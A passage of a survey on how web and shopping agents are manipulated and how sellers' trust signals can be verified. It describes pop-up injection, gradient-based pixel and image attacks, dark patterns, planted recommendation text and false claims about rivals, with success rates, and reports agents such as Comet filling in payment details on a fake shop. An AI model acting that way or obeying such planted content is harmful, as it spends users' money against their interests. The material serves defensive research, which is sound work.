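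In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) put pop-ups on the screens of agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Each pop-up showed a summary of the user's request, told the agent where to click and had a banner reading "OK". Agents that saw only screenshots clicked the pop-up in 80% of attacked steps with Gemini 1.5 Pro and in 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents that also read the accessibility tree did about as badly on the same tasks. All five models in the study date from 2024.

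Those pop-ups used information that an attacker would rarely have. When Zhang and colleagues had a model guess the user's request from the screen, the screenshot-only agent based on GPT-4 Turbo clicked in 53.9% of attacked steps instead of 93.3%. When the pop-up said "click here" without giving coordinates, the rate fell to 11.3%. Labelling the banner "ADVERTISEMENT" helped less, and the agent still clicked 66.5% of the time. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

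People can see a pop-up, but the attack in *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025, first posted as *EnvInjection*) changes a page's pixels too slightly for them to notice. The attacker chooses a target action, such as a click at a certain point, and uses the model's gradients to find the pixel changes that make that action most likely. Monitors display colours differently, so the researchers also trained a small network to predict how the altered page would look in a screenshot. The attack succeeded in 96% to 98% of trials on five small open models from 2024 and 2025, while none of the older attacks they tried exceeded 35%.

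The attacker needs the model's weights and control of the page's source code. A script draws the altered picture and puts the page's real elements on top, fully transparent, so they still work for visitors. Screenshot-only agents can't detect this, but software that reads the page's styles would find nearly every element transparent.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that needs control of only one picture, such as a product photo. The researchers optimised each picture on many versions of a page, with different neighbouring products and positions, and targeted only the part of the model's answer that the agent's software turns into a click. On page layouts already used in the optimisation, agents chose the attacker's item in 91.9% of 2,250 tasks, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier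 attack.

Comparing the two views wouldn't help here, because if Tarn Home altered its kettle photo in this way, the name, price and alt text could all be true and consistent. One of the agents that Han and colleagues attacked read the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, and it chose the attacker's item 96.2% of the time. But the models were older open ones, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. Neither pixel study tested a model with private weights, so the results don't show that the strongest current agents would fail.

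### Manipulative design

A site can also steer an agent with a design that is fully visible and technically accurate. Researchers call such designs dark patterns. Common examples are a pre-ticked warranty, a countdown timer and a question with a double negative.

For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 test pages with designs that push users towards particular actions, and collected 100 more pages from real websites. On the test pages, the designs worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts by agents (70.8% for GPT-5) and 31.0% of attempts by people. When the designs were removed, no agent took those actions. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that worked from plain screenshots fell for the designs 68.3% of the time, against an average of 74.7% for four agents whose screenshots had numbered tags on the buttons. The underlying models also differed, so this is weak evidence that plain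 screenshots help.

The designs' success rate rose with model size, from 38.5% on the smallest version of Qwen-2.5-VL to 73.7% on the largest. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents easier to manipulate. But part of the rise may be because the smallest model, which completed only 11.7% of the tasks, often failed before it reached the designs.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 designs, including some of the same tricks. All six resisted false urgency and claims about what other customers had done, but in *DECEPTICON*, claims about other customers worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts. The results may differ because of the test pages, since Tang, Chen and colleagues built only one site for each design. Their agents often avoided a trap without noticing it, for example by picking the first product with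 a reasonable price.

Default settings were harder to handle. Four agents built on general-purpose models left a box ticked that shared the user's information, though two of them had noticed it. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user instead. Comparing the screen with the markup would have found nothing, because the box was ticked in both. A more useful check compares the order with the request. If the user asked for a kettle and the basket also contains a warranty, the warranty needs explaining.

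Asking the user sometimes helps. Tang, Chen and colleagues had 22 people do half the tasks alone and watch recordings of Operator doing the rest. They avoided the pre-ticked box in 33.3% of cases when working alone and 80% when supervising. Yet they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs while supervising, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. A confirmation message should therefore list the extras and the total rather than rely on the user to spot them.

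### Separating the page by author

Some newer systems work out who wrote each part of a page and limit what that part can make the agent do. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully tested of these systems. Prismata sits between the browser and the agent and needs no changes to the website.

Before the agent receives a page, Prismata makes three decisions:

1. A model reads only the user's task and decides which kinds of author matter for it: the site's developers, its users, sellers on a marketplace or outside parties such as advertisers.
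2. For each button, link and form field, a model decides whether the task needs it. The model receives the task, the element and the elements that enclose it, but nothing else on the page. A hostile review elsewhere therefore can't influence the decision.
3. Another model works inwards from the outermost element and labels each layer by its author before it can read the layer inside. If it finds a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything below as users' text without reading it. An inner layer can never get more trust than the layer around it.

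The third step follows the Biba integrity model of 1977, whose rules stop less trusted data from influencing more trusted data. Ordinary code then removes text the task doesn't need, makes other text from outsiders read-only and rejects any click that the decisions don't allow.

The customer asked for a summary of the kettle's reviews, one of which contains a fake "Read more" button with the reference number of "Buy now". Prismata would keep the reviews as read-only text. A summary doesn't require "Buy now", so the code should reject the click even if the forged button fools the agent. If the task were to buy a kettle, "Buy now" would be available and this protection would no longer apply.

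The design depends on outsiders' text rarely enclosing a working button. Villa and colleagues tested this on 5,664 real pages, using language models to find 90,408 pieces of text from outsiders. Only 1.2% enclosed anything an agent could click or fill in. Most of those came after a clue such as a heading or class name. In the other 94, about 0.1% of all the pieces, an attacker's text could reach the labelling model before any such clue.

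The researchers then attacked an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini with three kinds of pop-up, on working copies of shopping, forum and other sites.

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Model cost for 20 tasks, with caching | $1.105 | $1.623 |

The pop-ups' high success rate without Prismata also shows that they still work on a 2026 model, at least a small one. Prismata modestly reduces ordinary performance, by about one in nine of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. Its extra model requests, some of which can run at the same time, took roughly 2,350 seconds over the 20 tasks, compared with 1,650 for the agent's own requests without Prismata.

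Pop-ups are a fairly easy test, because the task hardly ever needs them and Prismata can remove them. Attacks in text that the agent has to read would be harder. The researchers also ran a benchmark that includes such text, but the benchmark's attacks fully succeeded in only one of 42 runs even without Prismata, so the test was not very informative.

Other systems hide outsiders' text completely. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a method that uses the structure of the DOM to find regions containing this text and blanks them out before the agent plans its actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) includes an accessibility tree in which variables replace untrusted text. An agent can buy a kettle without reading reviews, but an agent that has to compare reviews needs controlled access to their text.

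Prismata handles only text, so an altered product photo would get past it. Villa and colleagues also exclude from their scope fake reviews that merely make a product look better, since the agent may have good reason to read them. The largest gap is that Prismata assumes the site itself is honest. It recognises authors partly from headings, class names and `aria-label` attributes, all of which the site's owner writes. It could mark Tarn Home's description as a seller's text on Larkfield, but on Tarn Home's own website it would treat the description, the 4.9 rating and the copied "Overall Pick" badge as the developers' text.

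## Signals an agent can verify with the issuer or by cryptography

To check the "Overall Pick" badge on Tarn Home's own website, an agent needs evidence that Tarn Home doesn't control. It can ask the party that supposedly issued the badge, or check a digital signature that Tarn Home couldn't have produced.

### What a check needs

A reliable check has five parts:

1. **An identified issuer.** If a badge reads "Verified seller" and names no issuer, the agent has nobody to ask. The agent also needs a reason to accept the issuer, because a forger can invent a certification company that confirms everything.
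2. **A statement about one subject**, such as one shop or one order. Other shops could reuse a statement that names no subject.
3. **Evidence from outside the page.** A link under the badge may lead to the forger's server, so the agent should take the issuer's address or key from its own list.
4. **An expiry date or a way to withdraw the statement.** A shop can change owners after it passes a check.
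5. **Ordinary software that does the check** before the model sees the result.

The last part guards against agent data injection, such as a line on the page that reads "Larkfield has confirmed this badge". The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes Google's open standard for purchases by agents (AP2). It requires validation to run "in deterministic code", even where a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

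Several of the methods below use digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures:

```
signature = sign(message, private key)
verify(signature, message, public key) = true or false
```

If someone changes one digit of the message, verification fails. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but the message may still be false.

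### Domain names and TLS certificates

Nearly every online shop has a TLS certificate that an agent can verify. TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. According to *TLS Certificates*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, a certificate includes the server's host name, information about its owner, a validity period and the certificate authority that issued it. The browser checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it trusts and that the host name matches the address it opened.

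Before issuing an ordinary certificate, the authority only checks that the applicant controls the domain. In the usual method, described on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the authority generates a random number and asks the applicant to put it somewhere only an administrator can reach, such as the domain's DNS record. Certificates also expire fairly quickly. ct-radar, a search service for public certificate records, lists one for stripe.com that was valid for 99 days, from 8 April to 16 July 2026.

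A valid certificate shows that the agent has reached a server for that domain and that nobody altered the page on the way. It doesn't show that the domain belongs to the brand on the page, because anyone who registers a domain, including a scammer, can get a certificate for it.

### The fake Walmart

*Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a 2025 test in which a domain check would have changed the outcome. Guardio used the website builder Lovable to create an imitation Walmart shop from one prompt. It then opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Google Safe Browsing, which blocks known dangerous pages, was active but did not block the shop.

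In some runs, the agent put the watch in the basket and filled in the saved address and card details without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio, which sells protection against such scams, doesn't report how many runs ended each way, so the test shows only that the purchase could happen. Comet may behave differently now.

The imitation shop could have had a valid certificate, but Guardio couldn't have hosted it at walmart.com. Software that compared the shop's domain with a list of Walmart's official domains would have found the mismatch in every run, and could then have withheld the card details whatever the model had concluded about the page.

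The hard part is identifying the brand shown on a page, especially if its name appears only in a logo. A fake shop with an invented name would also pass the check, because it doesn't imitate a real brand. A stricter rule avoids both problems by releasing card details only to domains that the user or the agent's provider has approved. Similarly, browsers normally offer a saved password only on the site where the user saved it. The drawback is that the user has to approve every new shop that the provider hasn't approved.

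Guardio also sent Comet an email made to look like it came from a manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days without a Safe Browsing warning. Comet opened the page and helped the user fill in the login form. Comparing the page's domain with the bank's real one would have exposed the page on its first day.

### The second "Stripe, Inc"

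Certificate authorities once sold a product based on company names, which might seem easier to compare than domains. The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019) explains that extended validation certificates, introduced in 2007, required the authority to verify that the applicant was a genuine legal entity. Browsers displayed the company's name prominently beside the address.

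The company name on an extended validation certificate can be accurate and still mislead people. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* recounts how, in 2017, Ian Carroll spent $100 registering a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and $77 on an extended validation certificate for it. Safari then hid the site's address and displayed "Stripe, Inc" in its place. Carroll's company really had that name, but it wasn't the payment company most people would think of.

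The authority, Comodo CA (later renamed Sectigo), revoked the certificate in March 2018. Its own account, *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*, acknowledges that Carroll's company was a legal entity. A rival authority, DigiCert (2018), flagged new requests for names that already had a certificate in another customer's account, but admitted that its process for settling such conflicts was not well defined.

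Browsers soon stopped displaying the company name from Extended Validation certificates. According to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*, Safari dropped the name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox scheduled its removal from the address bar for September and October 2019. According to Chromium's documentation, Chrome's security team had concluded from its own research and earlier studies that the indicator didn't protect users as intended. Hunt argues in *Extended Validation Certificates are Really Really Dead* that relying on the absence of a positive sign was never sensible.

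Part of this objection doesn't apply to agents, because software can check for the green label every time, while people overlook its absence. But different companies can still share a name, so "Stripe, Inc" alone doesn't prove identity. AP2's format for describing a merchant requires a name and an identifier but not a website, and a developer who compared only the names would recreate Carroll's loophole.

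### Looking up a "Verified seller" badge

Suppose that an agent finds the kettle on Tarn Home's own website, at `tarnhome.example`, next to a badge that reads "Verified seller". The badge's alt text names Larkfield as the issuer. If Larkfield offered a lookup service, the agent's software could check the badge as follows:

1. It finds Larkfield on its own list of accepted issuers and takes the address of the lookup service from there.
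2. It reads the shop's domain from the browser, which has already checked the TLS certificate.
3. It asks Larkfield whether that domain belongs to a verified seller.
4. It compares the domain in the answer with the one in the browser, character by character.
5. It checks the status and the expiry date, then allows or blocks the purchase.

Larkfield's answer might look like this:

```
{"seller": "Tarn Home",
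 "domain": "tarnhome.example",
 "status": "active",
 "checked": "company registration and bank account",
 "expires": "2027-01-31"}
```

The agent should check for an exact domain match because a forger might register `tarnhome-offers.example`, which contains the seller's name but belongs to someone else.

| Larkfield's answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Active, for this domain | Accept the badge and proceed |
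| Active, but for another domain | Treat the badge as copied and refuse to pay |
| No such seller | Refuse to pay and tell the user why |
| Expired last week | Ignore the badge, because the shop may simply have forgotten to remove it |
| No answer | Ignore the badge and ask the user before paying |

A false badge counts against a shop more than a missing one, because a shop without a badge has made no claim. A confirmed badge covers only the items under "checked", and Larkfield hasn't tested the kettle. If Larkfield's checks are lax, even a confirmed badge can mislead, as TRUSTe's seals did.

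The agent could look up the kettle's rating the same way. If Tarn Home's site shows 4.9 and Larkfield's records show 3.1, the agent can use 3.1. This check exposes an invented rating, but not one the seller raised by paying for reviews.

Larkfield's service is imaginary, but a similar register exists for software that signs images. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) lets anyone search for products that have passed its tests. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a buyer can use the register to confirm a vendor's claim without relying on the vendor's website. A marketplace could publish its badges in a similar way.

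### Verifiable Credentials

A lookup reveals to Larkfield which shop the agent is visiting. The agent can often avoid this with a Verifiable Credential, because the shop itself supplies a statement that Larkfield has already signed. In W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024), the issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier checks it. W3C's example is a university that issues a degree certificate, which a graduate later shows to an employer.

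Here Larkfield would be the issuer, Tarn Home the holder and the agent's software the verifier. Slightly shortened, the credential might look like this:

```
{"type": ["VerifiableCredential", "VerifiedSeller"],
 "issuer": "https://larkfield.example",
 "validFrom": "2026-11-01T00:00:00Z",
 "validUntil": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z",
 "credentialSubject": {"id": "https://tarnhome.example"},
 "credentialStatus": { ... },
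 "proof": { ... }}
```

The software checks the signature in `proof` with Larkfield's public key, then the dates, then whether Larkfield has revoked the credential. W3C's data model describes registries that a verifier can consult for keys and revocations. Finally, the software compares the subject with the domain in the browser. If another shop copies the whole file, the signature will still be valid, but the shop's domain won't match the subject.

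A signed credential may look like the JSON-LD that any site can write, and an unsigned copy would be just as worthless as a trust signal. The signature helps only if the agent verifies it, so a model that only reads the text gains nothing from it.

Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reports that W3C made version 2.0 a standard in May 2025 and quotes W3C's chief executive on uses in health, finance, travel and education. The standard settles the format, but for shopping agents to use it, marketplaces would have to issue seller credentials, shops would have to present them and agents would have to check them. The standard's publication is not evidence that any of this happens at scale.

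### Content credentials for images

C2PA's content credentials are records attached to media files. The software that creates or edits a picture records what it did, including any use of AI, and signs the record. C2PA's verification tool reports "Valid" if the record and the picture are intact, and "Trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. A scammer might therefore produce a valid credential with an unrecognised key.

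Neither result means that the record is accurate. C2PA's explainer says that credentials do not indicate whether the information about a file's origin is "true".

Content credentials are also poorly suited to badges, because the signature on a badge image doesn't cover the product beside it. If Larkfield signs its "Overall Pick" image, Tarn Home can copy the file with its credential and place it beside a kettle. The check will still return "Trusted", because Larkfield did make the image.

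C2PA credentials suit product photos better. An agent could learn that software generated the picture of the kettle, provided the software recorded this and nobody removed the record. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can strip the credential. Agents that work from screenshots therefore need separate software to fetch the original file.

C2PA opened its testing programme in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue for testing. C2PA advises people to treat files without valid credentials cautiously, but with so few tested products, an ordinary shop's photo will often lack a credential for innocent reasons.

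### Signed checkouts and payment mandates

Payment protocols can protect the terms of a purchase. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents that Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, introduced for Google. If Tarn Home supported both and the user was present, buying the kettle would work roughly like this:

1. Tarn Home's server lists the items, prices and total, and signs the list.
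2. The agent's platform gets Tarn Home's public key from a fixed location on `tarnhome.example` and verifies the signature. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires this before the platform shows the checkout to the user.
3. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the user the order and asks her to approve it, for example with a fingerprint.
4. After she approves, the software signs two "mandates". The Checkout Mandate tells Tarn Home that she agreed to this order, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment.
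5. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate before it releases a payment token, and Tarn Home checks the Checkout Mandate before it completes the order.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code that the software computes from the signed checkout:

```
checkout_hash = SHA-256(signed checkout)
```

If someone changes £34 to £43 after the user has approved the order, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail. A UCP checkout also expires, by default six hours after it is created.

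This process doesn't test the kettle's rating, but the signed data in AP2's sample checkout includes a return policy. If Tarn Home signs "free returns within 14 days" and later refuses a return, the user has stronger evidence of the promise than a web page could provide, because Tarn Home could have edited the page.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a shop is genuine. The fake Walmart could publish a key on its own domain and sign its prices with it, and every signature would be valid. AP2 can limit the damage when a user lets an agent buy while she is away. She signs limits in advance, such as permitted shops, products and amounts, and the agent signs the final order with its own key. In AP2's sample, this authorization expires after one hour.

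The shop itself checks the list of allowed merchants in the Checkout Mandate, so a dishonest shop could skip that step. The Payment Mandate can contain a separate list of allowed payees, which goes to the company holding the card details. This second list protects the user because that company can refuse to pay the fake Walmart whatever the shop does.

Stripe built the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) with OpenAI and Meta, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Under ACP, the shop's server returns the current basket and total with every response. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* lists a signature for delegating payment, another for order updates, and TLS for all traffic, but doesn't mention a shop's signature on the basket or the price. TLS protects both in transit but doesn't give the user a signed copy to show in a dispute.

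Some protocols verify the agent rather than the merchant. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describes how an agent signs its requests so that a merchant can recognise it, but the agent learns nothing about the merchant from this. *AGTP Merchant Identity and Agentic Commerce Binding* (2026), a proposal without official standing, calls this lack of merchant verification the "merchant identity gap" and suggests a signed identity record for each merchant.

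### How far the payment protocols have spread

AP2 is still at an early stage. Its documentation describes truly agentic purchases as coming "in the near future", and its code samples use mock payment services. Work on the standard has moved to an industry body, the FIDO Alliance (2026), which announced in April that it would draw on contributions from Google and Mastercard. A July assessment by the website-scanning company Lumar, *AP2*, found early pilots and no upward trend.

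UCP has spread much further, mostly because of Shopify. Lumar's *UCP profile* reports that Shopify switched it on for every store in June 2026, and that every live profile Lumar had found was on Shopify. Walmart and Target helped to develop UCP but had no profile of their own. UCP adoption doesn't show how many shops sign their prices, because the AP2 extension is optional. Lumar's scanner also looks for shops that announce AP2 support without publishing a key, and for shops that publish their private key by mistake, which would let anyone sign as the shop.

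ACP has lost ground. According to Lumar's *ACP*, OpenAI ended Instant Checkout, its system for buying inside ChatGPT, in March 2026 after about five months, and only about 30 merchants had ever gone live. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026) describes the change as a move towards checkouts that merchants control. That leaves many purchases on ordinary web pages, where an agent may be able to verify only the domain and its certificate.

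### Cost, gatekeeping and privacy

If verification is cheap enough for a small honest shop, a scammer can probably afford it too. Carroll's company and certificate, for example, cost $177 together. Stricter checks would deter more scammers but also exclude more small shops. AP2's designers argue that without a common standard, merchants would have to support several incompatible systems, which would hurt small and medium-sized businesses most. Shopify's decision suggests that a platform can spare its shops most of the technical work, but that this makes them more dependent on it.

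Every system here also needs someone to decide whose signature counts. *Agentic Commerce Protocol* states that each AI platform manages its own onboarding, so adopting the open standard doesn't get a shop into ChatGPT. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance's payments group. They know a lot about fraud, but they also have a stake in how agents pay. Comodo CA revoked a lawful company's certificate, which shows how much depends on an issuer's judgement.

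Lookups are a particular problem for privacy. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* makes the general point that a central identity provider learns which services a person uses. An agent's provider could avoid this by downloading Larkfield's whole list of verified sellers once a day. Signed credentials also help, unless the agent has to ask the issuer about revocation each time. But they can reveal more than the holder wants. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products may override C2PA's privacy guidance, and notes that C2PA itself recognises that people may lose control over personal information.

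The most serious objection is that agents might shun every shop without a credential. Suppose that 1 shop in 100 is dishonest, that no dishonest shop can get a credential, and that a share a of honest shops has one. Then

```
share of uncredentialed shops that are dishonest
    = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − a))
```

If 5% of honest shops have a credential, the result is about 1.05%, so the agent learns almost nothing from a missing credential. Even at 95%, the result is only about 17%, so five out of six shops that the agent rejected for lacking a credential would be honest. These figures illustrate Hunt's objection to extended validation. An agent can reasonably trust a shop more for having a confirmed credential, but for now it has little reason to trust a shop less for lacking one.

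### From unverifiable to verifiable

The table starts with signals an agent can't confirm with anyone and ends with the check already available on nearly every shop.

| Signal | Check outside the page | What a successful check proves | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA label | None | – | – |
| Rating in a seller's own JSON-LD | None, unless it names a source that the agent can ask | – | – |
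| Badge image with no named issuer | None | – | – |
| Photo with a content credential | Signature and C2PA's list of signers | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed it since | 54 tested products by May |
| Marketplace badge or rating | Query to the marketplace | The marketplace's records contain it for this seller or product | Only where a marketplace offers a lookup |
| Verifiable Credential for a seller | Signature, dates, revocation and domain | The issuer made this statement about this shop | The standard exists, but use by shops is unclear |
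| Signed checkout (AP2 with UCP) | Key on the shop's own domain | The shop offered these items at this price | Early pilots |
| Domain name with a TLS certificate | Certificate authority, plus a list of official domains | The agent has reached the domain it meant to reach | Nearly every shop |

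## Why a verified source can still mislead an agent

Suppose Tarn Home passes every check an agent can make. Larkfield confirms its identity, the signature on its checkout is valid, and the kettle really costs £34. But in the product description, Tarn Home falsely claims that the maker of a cheaper kettle, the Brackley B1, has stopped producing it and that the K2 is its replacement. The checks don't catch this because they cover only who Tarn Home is and what it charges, not what it writes about other companies' kettles.

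### Telling manipulation from marketing

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested how far sellers can push AI systems to prefer their products. They put invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search service, to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon. Planted text raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. These rates are a poor guide to current products because the planted text was mostly instructions and the systems date from 2024.

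The researchers also had GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose among plugins that fetch news. Wild claims, such as an accusation that all the rival providers had links to human trafficking, swayed the models, but praising a plugin as the best news source on the internet didn't. The researchers report that such claims worked without any instruction to choose the plugin, although the news example they print ends with one.

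With four competing products, each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did. But when several attacked at once, all of them tended to lose, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

Nestaas and colleagues saw no clear line between manipulation and matching the words people search for, which search engines have long encouraged sites to do. If a user searches for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a shop that describes its phones in those words is likely to get the recommendation, even if the description is false. To flag the description as manipulation, a filter might have to determine whether it is true.

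### A false claim behind a valid order

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found the same difficulty in the payment standard AP2. In their test, a merchant falsely claimed that the cheaper of two suitable products was no longer available and that the more expensive one had replaced it. An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 test purchases. Every signature was valid because the order contained a product the merchant really offered, at the displayed price.

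The researchers built a defence that blocks orders whose contents or prices differ from the listing. It can't block this attack because the order matches the listing. It can only prompt the user to confirm the extra spending, and it skips the prompt when the user has already set a budget that covers the expensive product.

### One sentence about a rival package

In October 2026 the same three researchers, Louck, Dvir and Stulman, proposed a way to catch such claims without judging whether they are true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, they studied coding agents that choose software packages from a registry, a public catalogue where anyone can publish code for others to install.

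In the paper's main example, a user asks for a package that manages connections, and the agent finds connreef and poolwarden. Connreef has 69 times as many weekly downloads, and its latest release is fourteen months newer. But poolwarden's publisher has added a sentence to the package's description claiming that poolwarden is the maintained successor and that connreef is no longer developed. The agent installs poolwarden. The publisher used its own account and the normal publishing form, and the sentence contains no instruction.

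The researchers built 72 such cases for four registries: 24 for PyPI, 21 for npm, 15 for Go modules and 12 for crates.io. Each of 24 pairs of packages appeared in three versions, which differed in how strongly the registry's data favoured the honest package. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases, and the open model gpt-oss:120b chose it in 59. In 180 control trials without the false sentence, neither model chose the wrong package.

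A valid digital signature on the attacker's package did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases. The signature proved only that the publisher had issued its own package, but the model cited it in half of its replies as a reason to believe the claim about the rival.

Some models resisted the attack. When the agent had to call an installation tool instead of just naming its choice, GPT-5.5 picked the attacker's package in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 picked it in 43. Larger and newer models were not consistently more resistant, so a user can't assume that a newer model is safe.

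### Why naming the author doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent who wrote each description. Louck and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and compared them with deleting text. The last column shows how often each one changed the model's choice between real packages with no planted claim.

| What the agent received | Successful attacks, of 72 | Honest choices changed |
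|---|---|---|
| Each description labelled as its publisher's statement | 72 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a warning that nobody had checked claims about other packages | 51 | 9.3% |
| The suspect sentence inside a note saying it must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| The description without the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| No description | 0 | 21.0% |

With the plain label, the model repeated that the claim came from the publisher but then reasoned as if it were true. The note around the suspect sentence worked much better. However, in one of the three attacks that still succeeded, the model mistook the note for a warning from the registry about the honest package. A platform's disclaimer can therefore make a false claim seem to come from the platform itself.

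### How a standing check works

Louck and colleagues read twelve published defences for agents. Each checks where a text came from, how much it influenced the decision, or whether the agent's action serves the user's request. The sentence about connreef passes all three checks because it came through the registry's normal channel, descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user asked for a package.

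The researchers add a test of standing, which means whether a speaker's confirmed identity entitles it to make a claim about a given subject. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

```
admissible(speaker, subject, kind of claim) =
    true     if the speaker is the subject
    true     if the platform gave the speaker authority over this kind of claim
    false    otherwise
```

Poolwarden's publisher can describe poolwarden but has no authority to announce that connreef's development has stopped, even if that is true. Checking whether it is true would require asking connreef's developers, but the registry already records who published each package.

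On Larkfield, the check could handle Tarn Home's description in four steps:

1. Larkfield's account records identify Tarn Home as the author.
2. A language model, separate from the shopping agent, looks for claims about other products in the same search results. It finds the one about the Brackley B1.
3. Ordinary software compares the author with the subject and looks up whether Larkfield lets Tarn Home announce the end of other companies' products. It doesn't.
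4. A model marks the sentence, software deletes it, and the agent chooses from what remains.

The agent may still pick the K2, but it will base that choice on the kettle's price, ratings and features. In the researchers' set-up, the check added one model request and raised the cost of a decision by about 13%.

### Results and the cost of deleted text

The attack succeeded in 131 of 144 trials on the two main models (72 successes on Gemini and 59 on gpt-oss:120b). The researchers then applied several defences to those 131 attacks and to 348 choices between real npm packages.

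| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then delete the sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Standing check, then delete the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard, which measures a text's influence | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL's strict policy stopped the attacks by refusing every task, because when the user hasn't named a package, the name can only come from the registry. CaMeL and AttriGuard were designed for other attacks, so the table is a poor general ranking of the systems. The standing check changed none of 348 choices, so the true rate at which it changes choices on similar packages is probably below about 1.1%.

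The check flagged 6 of 645 pairs of real packages or products (0.9%). Some of the flags were correct under the check's rule. For example, the publisher of neo-async describes it as a faster replacement for a package called async. Deleting the text of the five flagged npm packages didn't change any choice.

The researchers then tried the attack on thirteen more models. It succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%), with rates from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. After the researchers deleted the false sentence, models still chose the attacker's package in 44 of those 426 cases (10.3%), or about 5% of all decisions. The attack didn't cause all 44, because models chose the attacker's package in 28 of the 426 cases even with no description. One small model often mistook the earlier of two dates for the later. Even so, the attack survived the deletion on several of the thirteen models,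 while the researchers had predicted at most one.

These totals understate how crude deletion is. A harsher test skipped the standing check and deleted any text a model found suspicious. This changed 3 of 353 honest choices on gpt-oss:120b and 9 of 353 on Gemini. Of those twelve changes, four made the choice worse, two improved it and six made no real difference. Publishers who lost text kept only 28% to 42% of their descriptions on average, partly because the model often marked harmless statements about their own packages as suspicious.

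### What the check misses

The rule's largest gap is that it lets publishers make any claim about their own products, even a false one. It therefore allows ToolHijacker, a published attack in which someone writes an optimised description of their own tool. It would also allow most of the forgeries a seller like Tarn Home might try, including a 4.9 rating, a flattering ARIA label or a copied "Overall Pick" badge. A platform could close part of this gap by reserving certain claims, such as its own badges, for itself.

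The check also misses planted decision criteria. If Tarn Home writes that a good kettle must hold exactly 1.7 litres, the sentence isn't about any particular kettle, so the check has no subject to compare with the author. The agent may still use that criterion to rule out the Brackley B1.

Attackers could also try to word a claim so that the check misses it. The researchers gave an attacking model full knowledge of the check, and 27 of its 30 templates passed in every trial. But the 29 templates they tested on the agent changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The vagueness that got a claim past the check usually also made it unpersuasive. Attributing the claim to an anonymous third party kept most of its persuasive effect, but the check caught all 72 of those versions.

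The attack's success also depends on the kind of claim. In Louck and colleagues' own shopping test, the user wanted the product with the best star rating, and the attacker disputed the rating or the product's condition. These false claims changed at most 4 of 59 choices. When the researchers reran the AP2 scenarios with the same model, false claims about discontinued products changed 39 of 75 choices. An agent can read a star rating on the page, but a listing rarely shows whether a product is still in production. For Tarn Home, a false claim that the Brackley B1 is being discontinued would therefore probably work better than one about its rating.

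### How models respond to signs of authority

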